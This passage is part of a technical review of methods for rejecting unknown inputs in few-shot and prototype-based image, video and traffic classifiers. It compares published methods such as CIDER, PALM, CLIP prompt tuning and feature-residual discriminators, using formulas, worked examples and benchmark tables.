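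Both methods depend on careful training. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ didn't train to a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with a larger network, probably because of the gradient penalty, and that DDU was more stable. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a warning that the reliability of such single-network methods varies with the architecture and training choices. Both methods are also hard to use in few-shot tasks, because DUQ learns a matrix for each class and DDU a covariance, and five examples are too few to estimate either without something like Bateni and colleagues' blending.

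### When vector length sets the confidence

Some systems score a class by the dot product of the query and the prototype, $\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{c}_k$, instead of a distance. In *MOCHI*, Mattos and Silva (2026) examine this scoring in models that learn from many networks, such as networks of linked documents, and then classify the nodes of a new network from a few examples. The dot product multiplies the lengths of the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, so both lengths affect the confidence.

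With prototypes at (2, 0) and (0, 2), a query at (1, 0.5) has dot products of 2 and 1, and the softmax gives the first class 73%. A query at (4, 2) points in the same direction but has dot products of 8 and 4, which gives the first class 98%. In these graph models, the length of an embedding often reflects how many links a node has, so a node can get a confident label merely because it has many links.

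When classes are scored by dot product, the length of a prototype can change the label. With prototypes at (1, 0) and (3, 0), a query on the first prototype scores 1 and 3, so the second class gets 88%. Squared Euclidean distance avoids this error because it includes the prototype's length as a bias, and it gives the same result wherever the origin is. Confidence still rises as a query moves away from the boundary. With prototypes at (2, 0) and (0, 2), the first class gets 88% for a query at (1, 0.5) and 99.97% for a query at (4, 2).

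Scaling every embedding to length one would remove the effect of embedding length, but Mattos and Silva argue that in their setting it would also erase useful information about the network. They replace the prototypes with ridge regression, a linear classifier fitted to the support set with a penalty on large weights. The boundary can then move away from the origin, but the scores are still linear in the query's embedding, so a longer embedding tends to get a more extreme score.

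They also point out that the standard ways of correcting calibration need extra labelled data, which a few-shot task doesn't have. One could use validation tasks to choose a single scale for the scores, as Oreshkin and colleagues did to improve accuracy. That scale would be right on average, but it wouldn't correct for a long query or an unusual task.

### Averaging over possible classifiers

A Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of all the classifiers that fit the support set, so it should be less confident when the examples leave many possibilities open. *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* (Snell and Zemel, 2020) does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each class has a function that gives every image a logit. Before the model uses the support set, all the logits have mean zero, and two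 images have strongly correlated logits if their embeddings point in similar directions.

The labelled examples then raise the expected logit of their own class for similar images and lower those of the other classes. If a query's embedding is at right angles to every support embedding, the examples carry no information about it, so its expected logits stay at zero and all the classes get the same probability. This default is more sensible than a prototypical network's, but it depends only on direction, so a query that points the same way as the pugs gets a pug label however far away it is.

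Exact averaging isn't possible with a softmax, so Snell and Zemel replace it with a product of pairwise comparisons:

$$p(y=i)\approx\prod_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_i-f_j)}}$$

where $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$. For logits of 2, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the first class 0.787 and the product gives 0.776. Adding an extra random variable for each comparison, from a family called Pólya-Gamma, turns the problem into one with exact Gaussian formulas. The program alternates between sampling these variables and sampling the logits, then averages the predictions. The cost grows with the cube of the number of support examples, which is no obstacle when there are 25.

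With the four-block encoder, the version trained to predict the queries reached 79.07% accuracy on CUB and 67.14% on miniImageNet in 5-shot tests, compared with 75.93% and 64.07% for a prototypical network. Snell and Zemel also report that their classifiers were the best calibrated overall in 5-shot tests on CUB, judged by ECE, the Brier score and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

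They then corrupted both the support images and the queries. The table compares the same version with a prototypical network in 5-way 5-shot tests. A lower Brier score is better.

| Test | Prototypical, accuracy | Gaussian process, accuracy | Prototypical, Brier | Gaussian process, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, random noise | 32.28% | 33.01% | 0.778 | 0.771 |
| miniImageNet, random noise | 29.97% | 33.29% | 0.781 | 0.760 |
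| CUB, blur | 46.78% | 49.44% | 0.676 | 0.695 |
| miniImageNet, blur | 36.92% | 38.95% | 0.737 | 0.780 |

With random noise, neither method is much better than giving every class 20%, which scores 0.8. With blur, the Gaussian process labels more queries correctly but has worse probabilities, so its good calibration on clean images didn't carry over, possibly because the product treats the pairwise comparisons as independent evidence, which can make the model overconfident. Other Bayesian methods can also give poor probabilities. One version of Bayesian MAML, which keeps several possible sets of network weights instead of one, scored 1.133 on the noisy bird photographs, far worse than the 0.8 for uniform guessing.

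Snell and Zemel tested rejection on tasks with five known and five unknown classes, using 15 queries from each class. Their method was the best calibrated and also generally had the highest AUROC for rejecting unknown queries. But it differs from the others in its similarity measure and training as well as its calibration, and any of these could explain the result. The rejection score was the negative of the largest logit, so the test did not use the calibrated probabilities.

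## What changes when there is more data or a large pretrained model?

With hundreds of labelled images per class and a fixed list of classes, there is little uncertainty about where each prototype belongs, and the prototypes can become a permanent part of the trained network. If a large encoder has been pretrained on other data, a few examples per class may be enough without further training.

### Prototypes on a sphere

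Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, store one prototype per class and adjust it throughout training. Their method, CIDER, scales every embedding $\mathbf{z}$ and every prototype $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ to length one, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere. For $N$ images and $C$ classes, it adds up a compactness loss and a dispersion loss, with a weight on the first:

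$$L_{comp}=-\frac1N\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\boldsymbol{\mu}_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\boldsymbol{\mu}_j/\tau)}$$

$$L_{disp}=\frac1C\sum_c\log\Big[\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c}\exp(\boldsymbol{\mu}_c^\top\boldsymbol{\mu}_j/\tau)\Big]$$

The compactness loss is the usual prototypical loss with cosine similarity scaled by a constant $1/\tau$, as in Oreshkin and colleagues' experiments. The dispersion loss, which is new, depends only on the prototypes and falls as they move apart.

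Suppose there are two classes, $\tau$ is 0.1, the prototypes are 60 degrees apart and an image lies exactly on its own prototype. Its similarities to the two prototypes are 1 and 0.5, so its class gets a probability of 0.993 and the compactness loss is only 0.007. Reducing that loss further would do little to separate the classes. The dispersion loss is 5, and it keeps falling as the prototypes move apart, reaching −10 when they are on opposite sides of the sphere. The extra separation matters for rejection because an unknown input on a sphere can't be arbitrarily far from every known class. It has to fit between them, and the dispersion loss widens those gaps.

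After each image, CIDER moves the prototype for that image's class slightly towards the image's embedding, then rescales the prototype to length one. The prototype is therefore a running average over thousands of images rather than the mean of five.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) give each class several prototypes in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, PALM, treats each prototype $\mathbf{p}_k^c$ as the centre of a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent on a sphere of a round Gaussian. The probability of class $c$ becomes

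$$p(y=c\mid\mathbf{z})=\frac{\sum_k w_k^c\exp(\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{p}_k^c/\tau)}{\sum_j\sum_k w_k^j\exp(\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{p}_k^j/\tau)}$$

where $w_k^c$ is the share of the image that goes to prototype $k$ of class $c$. A balancing step spreads each class's images about evenly over its prototypes, so that one prototype can't take them all. A second loss pulls the prototypes of a class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

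PALM's standard version has six prototypes for every class, whether the class is apples or lions. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained it on CIFAR-100 and found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes in almost the same place. The pairs included leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, and bus and train. Their own method, APEX, chooses the number for each class before training. It takes embeddings of the class's images from DINOv2, a large image encoder, fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components, and picks the number $K$ that minimises

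$$N(K)\ln n-2\ln\hat L(K)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $N(K)$ is the number of parameters in the mixture, and $\hat L(K)$ is the likelihood of the best fit. With 500 images, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 3.1.

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, instead change the number of prototypes during training. Their method, PID, splits a prototype in two when the variance of its images is more than twice the average for the prototypes of its class. Later it removes prototypes that are too close to another class relative to their distance from the nearest other prototype of their own class. Under this splitting rule, a class with two prototypes can never gain a third, because twice the average of two variances is their sum, and neither variance can exceed that.

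The table gives averages for ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The "far" sets are house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes. The "near" sets are more like the training images. "Nearest neighbours" refers to a network trained to group images by class without prototypes. It scores an input by its distance to the training images.

| Method | Prototypes per class | Far, AUROC | Far, FPR95 | Near, AUROC | Near, FPR95 |
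|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | none | 74.62% | 83.57% | 72.28% | 87.24% |
| Nearest neighbours | none | 86.14% | 60.22% | 79.04% | 78.27% |
| CIDER | 1 | 87.21% | 46.97% | 77.19% | 77.88% |
| PALM | 6 | 92.47% | 33.41% | 79.79% | 66.48% |
| APEX | varies | 92.91% | 29.32% | 81.01% | 63.33% |
| PID | varies | 93.93% | 25.27% | 80.01% | 63.59% |

On the far sets, most of the gain in AUROC over the softmax comes without prototypes, and going from one prototype to six adds another five points. The case for adapting the number is weaker. When the APEX team shuffled their chosen numbers among the classes at random, FPR95 rose only from 30.10% to 30.81%, less than the margin of error of 1.29 points, so it hardly seems to matter which class gets which number. (Both figures are without the adjusted rejection score in the full version of APEX.)

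PID's lead depends on setting its splitting threshold to 2.0 times the average variance, which gives an FPR95 of 25.27%. The FPR95 is 36.70% at 1.9 and 38.56% at 2.1, and all five other thresholds in the paper give worse results than PALM. With 100 classes, the number of prototypes rose to 726 during training and then fell to 168. The final network therefore has fewer than two prototypes per class, which is closer to CIDER than to PALM.

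None of this solves the problem of unknown classes that come from the same kind of source as the known ones. CIFAR-10, one of the near sets, has the same kind of tiny photographs as CIFAR-100 but different classes. On it, the highest softmax probability has an AUROC of 76.30%, compared with 70.21% for PALM and 67.71% for PID. PID's best near result, 96.00%, is on ImageNet images that an earlier team had shrunk in a way that left artefacts. It gets 80.44% on a version without those artefacts, so it may be detecting the resizing more than the new classes.

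Methods differ less when they start from a pretrained encoder. With a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes, AUROC ranges only from 92.72% for nearest neighbours to 94.26% for APEX.

### From episodes to pretrained encoders

HyperMix, by Mehta and colleagues, uses both kinds of training. It first trains a ResNet-12 as an ordinary classifier, then uses episodes mainly to train a small second network. This network turns each support embedding into a vector of classifier weights, and the average of these vectors over a class's examples becomes the weight vector for that class. A prototypical network also averages over a class's examples, but HyperMix does so after a learned transformation of the embeddings.

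During training, HyperMix blends pairs of support images and blends queries with pseudo-unknowns. In a 5-way episode without guitars, an image that is 70% pug and 30% guitar gets a target of 0.76 for pug and 0.06 for each other class, because the guitar's 30% is shared equally among all five classes.

In 5-shot tests on CIFAR-FS, a prototypical network scored by highest probability had an AUROC of 75.42%, and adding the second network raised it to 78.38%. Adding ordinary pseudo-unknowns raised it to 81.68%, and the full method reached 82.43%, so the blending contributes less than a percentage point. Mahalanobis distance, which works well with plentiful data, reached only 63.67%. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to covariance estimates that are unreliable with so few examples.

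HyperMix still trains its encoder on the benchmark's own classes. In *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023) started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and adapted it with 2 to 16 images per class. They compared retraining all the weights with three methods that train fewer parameters. One freezes the encoder and trains only an output layer, another inserts small trainable layers, and the third adds ten trainable vectors to the input of each layer.

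The table gives their AUROC for the energy score with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones, averaged over four other datasets.

| What is trained | 2 images per class | 16 images per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 69.11% | 86.77% | 91.13% |
| Output layer only | 87.59% | 91.22% | 91.71% |
| Small inserted layers | 85.39% | 91.55% | 90.97% |
| Added input vectors | 87.06% | 89.86% | 90.21% |

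Retraining the whole model on two images per class makes it much worse at rejecting unknown inputs. Its AUROC, averaged over six scores, is 73.56%, while a nearest-neighbour score on the untouched encoder reaches about 86%. Dong and colleagues conclude that retraining destroys general knowledge that the encoder needs for rejection. They remedy this by joining the original embedding to the retrained one, which raises the average to 81.14%. Training only an output layer averages 87.1% in the same test, so leaving the encoder unchanged works better than retraining it and then repairing the loss.

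### Class names as prototypes

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The embedding of a class description can therefore serve as the class's prototype, without any labelled images of that class. To find the pugs in the dog folder, one can embed "a photo of a pug" and compare each photograph's embedding with it. Snell and colleagues did something similar in 2017 with lists of bird attributes, but they had to train on 150 species to link the attributes to images.

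The standard rejection score for CLIP, maximum concept matching (MCM), is the highest softmax probability over the cosine similarities $s_k$ between the image and the class texts. Given how badly softmax probability does in prototypical networks, this may seem a strange choice. However, MCM can use a temperature of 1, and CLIP's similarities differ little between classes. The sum in the softmax is then close to $C\exp(\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average similarity over the $C$ classes, so

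$$\text{MCM}\approx\frac1C\exp(\max_k s_k-\bar s)$$

The score measures how far the best class stands above the average one. It is still unaffected by anything common to all the classes, but with a thousand varied classes, an image that resembles none of them is unlikely to get a high score.

Text prototypes have a weakness that image prototypes don't, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space (the modality gap). In *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025) argue that an unknown image can be close to a class text because of this gap rather than because of what the image shows. Their first remedy is to compute the mean image embedding of each class, as a prototypical network does, and average the MCM scores from the text prototypes and the image prototypes.

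With 100 known ImageNet classes, adding image prototypes to the text score raised average AUROC from 94.48% to 95.79% and lowered FPR95 from 32.58% to 24.18%, without any training. The prototypes used all the training images, so this was not a few-shot test. The improvement also doesn't show that the modality gap caused the text score's weaker performance, because the combined score also uses thousands of labelled images, which could help even if there were no gap.

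Wang and colleagues' full method, SUPREME, does work with 16 images per class. It leaves CLIP frozen and learns one mapping from image embeddings into the text region and another back. One loss pulls each mapped image embedding towards its class text. Another compares the original embedding with its reconstruction, to keep the mapping from discarding useful detail. The rejection score compares the original embedding with the image prototypes and the mapped one with the text prototypes. Wang and colleagues report that SUPREME consistently beat earlier methods based on CLIP.

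### Tuning the prompt

The words "a photo of a" are an arbitrary choice. CoOp, a method for adapting CLIP, replaces them with trainable vectors:

$$[V_1][V_2]\ldots[V_L][\text{class name}]$$

The text encoder turns this sequence into the class's prototype. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce the classification loss on the few labelled images, while both encoders stay frozen. Sixteen vectors of 512 numbers each make about 8,000 numbers to learn, far fewer than in even the smallest image encoder.

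CoOp trains only on known classes. LoCoOp also uses patches of the training images that don't resemble the labelled class, such as the grass around a dog, as stand-ins for unknown inputs. It trains the model to give these patches nearly equal probabilities for every class. This combines the background negatives of Song and colleagues with PEELER's entropy loss.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* that such tuning can make CLIP worse at rejecting inputs unlike those in the usual tests. Their method, GOOD, trains like LoCoOp but penalises differences between the tuned model's class scores and the original CLIP's, especially on images where the original is confident. The table gives AUROC. The usual sets are iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures. NINCO and SSB-hard are harder sets for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The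 last column is for a test with 20 known classes and 10 unknown ones.

| Method | Usual sets, one image per class | NINCO | SSB-hard | 20 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP with MCM | 90.16% | 74.10% | 64.41% | 97.68% |
| LoCoOp | 91.62% | 69.19% | 63.16% | 92.34% |
| GOOD | 91.60% | 74.10% | 64.41% | 97.66% |

LoCoOp gains 1.5 points on the usual sets and loses up to five on the hard sets. GOOD keeps the gain and avoids the loss, but its results on the hard sets only match those of unmodified CLIP, to two decimal places. More examples help on the usual sets, where LoCoOp reaches 92.74% with 16 images per class and GOOD reaches 92.24%. With that many images, GOOD gives up some accuracy on known images, labelling 70.3% correctly compared with 72.1% for CoOp.

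Text also lets us write a prototype for an unknown class without a picture of it. For example, someone sorting dogs can add "a photo of a Labrador" as a negative. NegPrompt instead learns its negative prompts from images of the known classes, and it needs more than one image per class. In Li and colleagues' comparison, its AUROC on the usual datasets was 81.13% with one image per class and 90.57% with 16, and the higher score was barely above that of untuned CLIP.

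Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection*, use both sources of negatives, with some negative prompts containing fixed class names from other datasets and others containing learnable names. They average several learned prompts into each known class's prototype and give each class its own threshold, since photographs of cats may vary more than photographs of oxen. The threshold is a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of the class's scores, and the system rejects an input only if every class rejects it. The printed rule rejects inputs with a high score for the class, but the update formula after it treats inputs with low scores as unknown, which makes more sense. The standard deviation divides by the number of examples minus one, so this threshold can't be computed from a single image.

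### Frozen image encoders

An encoder trained only on images may be better at rejection than one trained on captions, because captions rarely mention the details that separate similar classes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared untuned encoders on ImageNet and the same four sets. DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 29.27%. SigCLIP, a CLIP-type model, had 54.23% with the best of four scores. Li and colleagues' figure for untuned CLIP with MCM was 44.46%, which is better than SigCLIP's but still much worse than DINOv2's. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made results worse on three of the four sets, so losing general knowledge is a risk even with plenty of data.

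Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, tested frozen encoders on a much finer distinction. Wrocław in Poland has hundreds of small bronze dwarf statues, many made in series that look nearly identical. The dataset has 1,691 photographs of 306 statues, with a median of four per statue. The system uses nearest neighbours rather than class means. It compares a query with every other photograph and names the statue in the best match. Class prototypes didn't improve DINOv2's accuracy. Kargın used every photograph as a query twice, once as a known statue and once as an unknown one, with all the statue's other photographs removed.

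The two rejection scores are the similarity to the best match and the margin, which is the difference in similarity between the best-matching statue and the second best. The last two columns show the share of unknown statues accepted when the threshold accepts 90% of known ones.

| Encoder | AUROC, similarity | AUROC, margin | Unknown accepted, similarity | Unknown accepted, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
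| DINOv2 | 89.6% | 92.7% | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| DINOv3 | 92.6% | 95.9% | 21.6% | 7.7% |

The margin also helped two encoders trained on captions, but they remained far behind. Using the margin instead of similarity reduced the share of unknown statues accepted from 67.4% to 59.1% for CLIP and from 43.8% to 27.7% for SigLIP 2.

This reverses the result from Jeong and colleagues' prototypical networks, where the smallest distance worked better than the ratio of the two smallest, probably because the statues are numerous and alike. Suppose a dim photograph of a known dwarf has a similarity of 0.62 to its own statue and 0.50 to the next, while a clear photograph of an unknown dwarf has 0.70 and 0.68. The unknown dwarf has the higher top similarity, but its margin over the second-best is only 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the known dwarf, so the margin ranks the two correctly. The light and sharpness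 of a photograph affect its similarity to all the statues, and subtracting the second-best similarity removes much of that effect.

The same subtraction removes useful information when the known classes are few and varied. If the support set has Newfoundlands, guitars and three kinds of vehicle, an unknown Labrador resembles one class far more than the rest and gets a large margin. Among 306 dwarfs, an unknown dwarf usually resembles several about equally, so its margin is small. The margin would still fail on an unknown dwarf that closely resembles exactly one in the collection.

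The 7.7% is probably optimistic for a tourist with a phone. Two photographers took 67.4% of the pictures, so a known query often matches another picture by the same person. When Kargın removed the other pictures by each query's photographer, DINOv2's accuracy at naming statues fell from 94.2% to 81.8%, mostly because fewer photographs of the right statue were left. When only one was left, accuracy was 60.4%. The rejection test kept the same photographer's other pictures, and it counted a known statue as accepted even if the system gave it the wrong name.

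### Has the encoder already seen the unknown classes?

In a few-shot task, a class counts as unknown if it is missing from the support set, even if the encoder was trained on it. An encoder trained on a large part of the web, for example, may well have been trained on thousands of photographs of Labradors. This overlap matters if a benchmark score is meant to predict how well a system will reject something new to the encoder, such as an undescribed species or a fault in a new machine. It is not a problem for someone sorting dog photographs, because the encoder they download has been trained on Labradors too.

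In Dong and colleagues' hardest test, the known classes come from CIFAR-100 and the unknown ones from Tiny-ImageNet. All 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes are also in ImageNet-21k, on which the encoder was trained, so it has already learned to recognise the "unknown" classes. This probably makes them easier to separate from the known ones. But CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet also share some classes, including lions, bees, oranges and lawn mowers. Unless the experiment left these out, a Tiny-ImageNet lion that the system correctly accepts as a lion counts as an error. These two overlaps tend to push the score in opposite directions, so the untouched encoder's AUROC of about 71% is hard to interpret.

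Overlap can also favour the known classes. Much of DINOv2's training data came from searching the web for images similar to those in ImageNet and other public datasets. When ImageNet supplies the known classes, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, the encoder has already trained on unusually many similar images. Users whose classes are rare in web images may not get as low an FPR95.

The statue test is safer in this respect. The photographs are public, so an encoder may have trained on some of them. This can raise the scores overall, but it does not favour known or unknown statues, because every statue is known in one half of the test and unknown in the other. Few-shot benchmarks that draw known and unknown classes at random from one pool have the same advantage.

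It is harder to tell how much overlap between pretraining and test classes raises a score. Kvinge and colleagues' encoder did far better on ImageNet classes that its starting weights had been trained on than on aircraft models, but airliners also look more alike than most ImageNet classes do, which could explain some of the gap. A cleaner experiment would train the same encoder twice, once with and once without the classes later used as unknowns, and compare how well it rejects them.

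## How well does rejection hold up in controlled comparisons and in use?

Researchers who propose a rejection method usually choose the encoder, datasets and rival methods themselves, and a small lead can disappear when someone else reruns the test. Two 2026 studies each compare several approaches on the same networks. One covers few-shot video tasks, and the other covers image classifiers trained on plentiful data.

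### Four ways to reject an unknown action

Berti and colleagues started from two few-shot video classifiers, STRM and SAFSAR. STRM builds its features from single frames. SAFSAR has a stronger encoder, pretrained on whole clips, and also uses text about the actions. They tried four approaches to rejection on each model:

- Plain scoring leaves the model as it is and uses SAFSAR's largest logit or STRM's highest softmax probability.
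- The entropy loss trains the model to give pseudo-unknowns equal probabilities for all classes. (This version pushes hardest on the most confident mistakes, which PEELER's version hardly corrects.)
- A "garbage" prototype starts at a random point and learns to attract pseudo-unknowns.
- A feature-residual discriminator is a small extra network that examines the difference between a clip and its nearest class.

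The discriminator starts work once the classifier has picked a class $\hat k$. Its input is the residual $\mathbf{r}=f(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{c}_{\hat k}$, where $\mathbf{c}_{\hat k}$ represents the chosen class, and its output $D(\mathbf{r})$ is a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts the clip if the score is above a threshold. The training loss is

$$L=\begin{cases}-\log D(\mathbf{r}) & \text{for a known clip with the right label}\\ -\log(1-D(\mathbf{r})) & \text{for a pseudo-unknown}\\ 0 & \text{for a known clip with the wrong label}\end{cases}$$

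Training uses equal numbers of correctly labelled known clips and pseudo-unknowns. Each pseudo-unknown is paired with the class it most resembles, so the discriminator is trained on the most likely confusions.

The residual's length is the distance to the class, but the discriminator can also use the residual's direction. Suppose a known clip has the residual (3, 0) and an unknown one has (0, 2). The unknown clip is the better match by distance. But clips of the same action may often differ in the first dimension, perhaps because of the camera angle, and rarely in the second. The discriminator can then learn to accept the known clip and reject the unknown one. One discriminator works for all classes, so a new action needs no further training.

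The table gives AUROC in 5-way 5-shot tests. Half the queries show unknown actions from the same dataset.

| Model and dataset | Plain scoring | Entropy loss | Garbage prototype | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRM, Diving48 (diving) | 58.92% | 67.01% | 71.71% | 75.73% |
| STRM, SSv2 (handling objects) | 61.94% | 64.29% | 58.15% | 70.82% |
| STRM, NTURGBD (daily activities) | 74.69% | 85.74% | 80.27% | 92.27% |
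| STRM, HMDB51 (general actions) | 70.49% | 75.18% | 78.85% | 77.59% |
| STRM, UCF101 (general actions) | 86.79% | 90.35% | 93.35% | 93.60% |
| SAFSAR, Diving48 | 71.49% | 74.60% | 75.82% | 76.55% |
| SAFSAR, SSv2 | 77.05% | 79.60% | 77.62% | 81.56% |
| SAFSAR, NTURGBD | 91.44% | 91.89% | 89.37% | 94.31% |
| SAFSAR, HMDB51 | 81.79% | 81.45% | 76.45% | 87.94% |
| SAFSAR, UCF101 | 98.03% | 98.31% | 81.91% | 98.89% |

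The gain from the entropy loss depends heavily on the base model. On NTURGBD, the loss adds 11 points to STRM's AUROC and less than half a point to SAFSAR's. Averaged over the five datasets, it adds 5.9 points for STRM and 1.2 for SAFSAR. SAFSAR has less room to improve, but it also starts with a better rejection score. Its plain version uses the raw logit, while STRM's uses a softmax probability, which discards the distance.

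The garbage prototype is the least reliable of the four. On UCF101 it lowered SAFSAR's 1-shot AUROC from 94.55% to 75.15% and its accuracy on known actions from 95.04% to 79.98%. It helped STRM on UCF101 but lowered its accuracy on SSv2 from 65.25% to 43.05%. Berti and colleagues suspect that SAFSAR's encoder memorised the training scenes, so the prototype represented the training set's unknown actions rather than unknown actions in general. They also stopped this training after 1,000 steps to limit overfitting, and that may have been too few steps to move the prototype from its random starting point to a useful position.

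Berti and colleagues' own discriminator has the highest AUROC in nine of the ten rows. Its lead over plain scoring is hard to interpret for STRM, because the residual it receives also restores the distance that the softmax removed. They didn't test STRM with a plain distance score.

An earlier experiment suggests how much the direction adds. Berti, Rosasco and colleagues (2022) introduced the discriminator in *One-Shot Open-Set Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, which classifies actions from the positions of a person's joints over 16 frames. Instead of a discriminator, their baseline turned the distance to the nearest class into a score and trained that score directly to separate known from unknown actions. When rejection is counted as one more class, the discriminator reached 67% accuracy with five known actions and the baseline 63%. The figures were 52% and 51% with ten known actions,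 and 43% and 41% with fifteen. These are averages over 100 training runs, so the advantage is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 7 to 18 points that STRM gained.

### Four training losses with plentiful data

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of four losses. Cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss. The prototype loss is the usual one for prototypical networks, plus a term that pulls each image towards its class's prototype. The triplet loss requires each image to be closer, by a set margin, to an image of its own class than to one of another class. The ranking loss trains each class's score to rank that class's images above all others.

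As in the tests of CIDER and PALM, the "near" test sets are more like the training images than the "far" ones.

| Training data | Loss | Accuracy | Near, AUROC | Far, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95% | 88.23% | 90.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06% | 87.87% | 91.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56% | 88.85% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ranking | 94.93% | 88.80% | 92.34% |
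| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10% | 80.94% | 80.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18% | 79.95% | 79.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00% | 76.95% | 80.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ranking | 77.21% | 79.32% | 77.68% |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66% | 83.54% | 91.16% |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07% | 80.78% | 89.73% |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12% | 74.44% | 84.70% |
| ImageNet-200 | Ranking | 86.71% | 82.47% | 90.54% |

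Cross-entropy is the safest choice in this table. The prototype loss performs about as well on CIFAR-10 but falls behind as the number of classes grows, and is 2.8 points worse on the near sets for ImageNet-200.

However, Genç and colleagues scored the prototype models by softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 and by highest softmax probability on the other two datasets, rather than by distance, their natural score. They scored the triplet models by distance to the nearest training image. They also chose the weight of the pulling term for accuracy on known classes. The chosen weight was 0.01 or 0.001, so training did little to keep known images close to their prototypes. They say that their results describe pairs of a loss and a score. In this comparison, a prototype loss with a probability score has no advantage over cross-entropy, and a prototype loss with a distance score remains untested.

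*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) compares four rejection scores on the same embeddings of encrypted network traffic. The task is to identify the type of service behind a connection from the sizes, directions and timing of its packets, with Microsoft Teams and two gaming services as the unknown applications. When the threshold accepted 95% of known connections, the softmax probability also accepted 55.9% of unknown ones, compared with 35.9% for similarity to the nearest prototype, 36.1% for the energy score and 32.8% for Mahalanobis distance. The advantage over softmax therefore comes from keeping absolute distance or logit size, not from prototypes in particular.

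### Does accuracy on known classes predict rejection?

The most accurate classifier is not always the best at rejecting unknown inputs. Berti and colleagues found that the accuracy and AUROC of the plain models rose together across their five video datasets, with a correlation of 0.84 for STRM and 0.97 to 0.99 for SAFSAR. But each correlation is based on five points, one per dataset, and a dataset with very distinct actions makes both classification and rejection easy. On NTURGBD, STRM labelled 95.14% of known clips correctly and SAFSAR 91.58%, yet STRM's AUROC was 17 points lower, partly because of its weaker rejection score.

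Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case for a link between accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones in *Open-Set Recognition*. On small image benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, but that figure combines several datasets and methods. Their ImageNet test is better evidence because it keeps the data the same and changes only the network. Across many types of network, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99. A vision transformer was an exception, but its pretraining had included some of the unknown classes.

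Vaze and colleagues then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing, which replaces target probabilities of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. Better training raised AUROC by an average of 13.9 points over six benchmarks, and scoring inputs by the largest logit instead of the highest probability added 1.7, for a total of 15.6. The improved classifier matched the best specialised method, even after they retrained that method in a similar way. Some published gains from rejection methods may therefore come from better training.

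Their theoretical explanation is weaker. They argue that a classifier with lower error on new images should be better calibrated, so its low confidence should more reliably indicate a problem. But good calibration on known classes doesn't guarantee low confidence on unknown ones.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard the unknown classes will be. Vaze and colleagues sorted the unknown bird species in CUB by how many attributes, such as bill shape, they share with a known species. The same classifier had an AUROC of 88.3% on species that shared few attributes and 79.3% on those that shared more. On ImageNet, choosing more similar unknown classes lowered AUROC by five to six points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6.

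Chen and colleagues, who found that stronger encoders can increase confident mistakes, propose a different kind of test for such close unknowns. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class to accept the input, combining evidence from that class's own examples with evidence from the embedding as a whole. It sets the balance between the two using only known examples. They report far fewer confident mistakes than with other methods on birds, aircraft and hard ImageNet classes when all methods reject the same share of known images.

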